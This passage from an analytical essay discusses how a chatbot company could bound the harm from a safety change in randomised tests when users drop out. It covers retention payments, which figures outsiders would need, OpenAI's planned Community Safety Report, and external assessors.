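Linkage involves the most sensitive data of any of these designs, but it doesn't require the company to share conversations or see medical records. The company could send an independent body only each user's name and arm, and get back the number of cases in each arm. That body would still have to hold a list of chatbot users alongside their medical histories, and a leak would be serious.

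### Paying people to stay

The company could also pay some users to keep using the chatbot. Suppose payments to a random 100,000 people in each arm raise retention to 95% in the control arm and 94.5% in the treated arm, so the trimming share falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. That would help with common harms, but 0.5% is still well above the 0.09% needed in the running example.

Because the payments are random, the company can also use them to learn how reluctant users differ from the rest. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 unpaid control users stay and 120 of those who stay come to harm, while 95,000 of 100,000 paid control users stay and 180 of those come to harm. If the payment drove nobody away and didn't change anyone's risk, the extra 15,000 stayers account for the extra 60 cases, a rate of 0.4%. This would give the company some evidence for choosing k, but people who stay because they are paid may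 not resemble those the change drove away.

But the payment could easily change the risk. Someone who logs in only to collect money may have short, safe conversations, which would make both versions look safer. Paying can also do harm, because it gives people a reason to keep using a chatbot that is feeding their delusions when they want to quit. A company shouldn't offer such payments to users it considers high-risk, even though it most needs data on their outcomes.

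Paying people to answer a survey, whether or not they still use the chatbot, is safer because it doesn't prolong anyone's exposure. The payment may still affect their answers, and the company has to keep payment details that tie a real identity to a chatbot account. Behaghel and colleagues add that randomising the size of a reward wastes part of the sample, because people offered less are less likely to respond.

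### What outsiders would need

An outside researcher can calculate Lee's bounds from three percentages and the name of the arm that retained more users. None of these reveals how many people use the chatbot.

| What outsiders could calculate | What the company would have to publish |
|---|---|
| Lee's bounds and the limit on k | Harm rate among stayers in each arm, the trimming share, and which arm retained more |
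| Worst-case bounds, and bounds without monotonicity | Also the share of each arm that stayed |
| Confidence intervals | Also the number of users assigned to each arm |
| Narrower bounds using risk scores | The same figures for each risk group, and each group's size |
| Corrections for classifier errors | Sensitivity and specificity in each arm |

The company would also have to define a stayer and a harm, give the measurement date, and state whether every user had the same chance of getting the changed version. It should commit to these choices before the test. Otherwise it could publish results from whichever week made the bounds look best.

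For each task in their experiment at Gap, Farach and colleagues use a short table to report the raw difference, both bounds with confidence intervals, the share trimmed and the arm trimmed. The bounds on the proportion of perfect scores are already wide, and sampling error makes the range much wider, with confidence intervals extending from a fall of 25 percentage points to a rise of 47.

Totals for a whole arm would reveal almost nothing about any individual. Figures for small risk groups might, but the company could merge groups with only a few cases. Its stronger objection would probably be commercial, since the trimming share would show competitors how much a safety change reduces user retention.

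OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report that could include such figures. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company announced it on 30 October 2026. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI says the report will cover violence prevention, other safety issues and the effectiveness of its safeguards, with anonymised examples and "relevant data to support these findings".

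The announcement doesn't list the figures the report will contain. Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans or chats it ends automatically, or the error rates of its age-prediction system. The announcement reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, but not how many users or conversations they came from. Rijo's account doesn't mention randomised comparisons or retention.

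Some of the new safeguards would create missing data. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The number of recorded violent conversations would then fall even if the person continued them on another chatbot. A before-and-after comparison in the report couldn't distinguish that fall from a real reduction in harm.

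Outsiders might also be able to calculate bounds without OpenAI publishing its data. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems, with a secure environment on site. An assessor with access to a test's retention and harm counts could publish the bounds and the assumptions behind them without publishing the counts. OpenAI would have to let assessors examine those counts, if it doesn't already.
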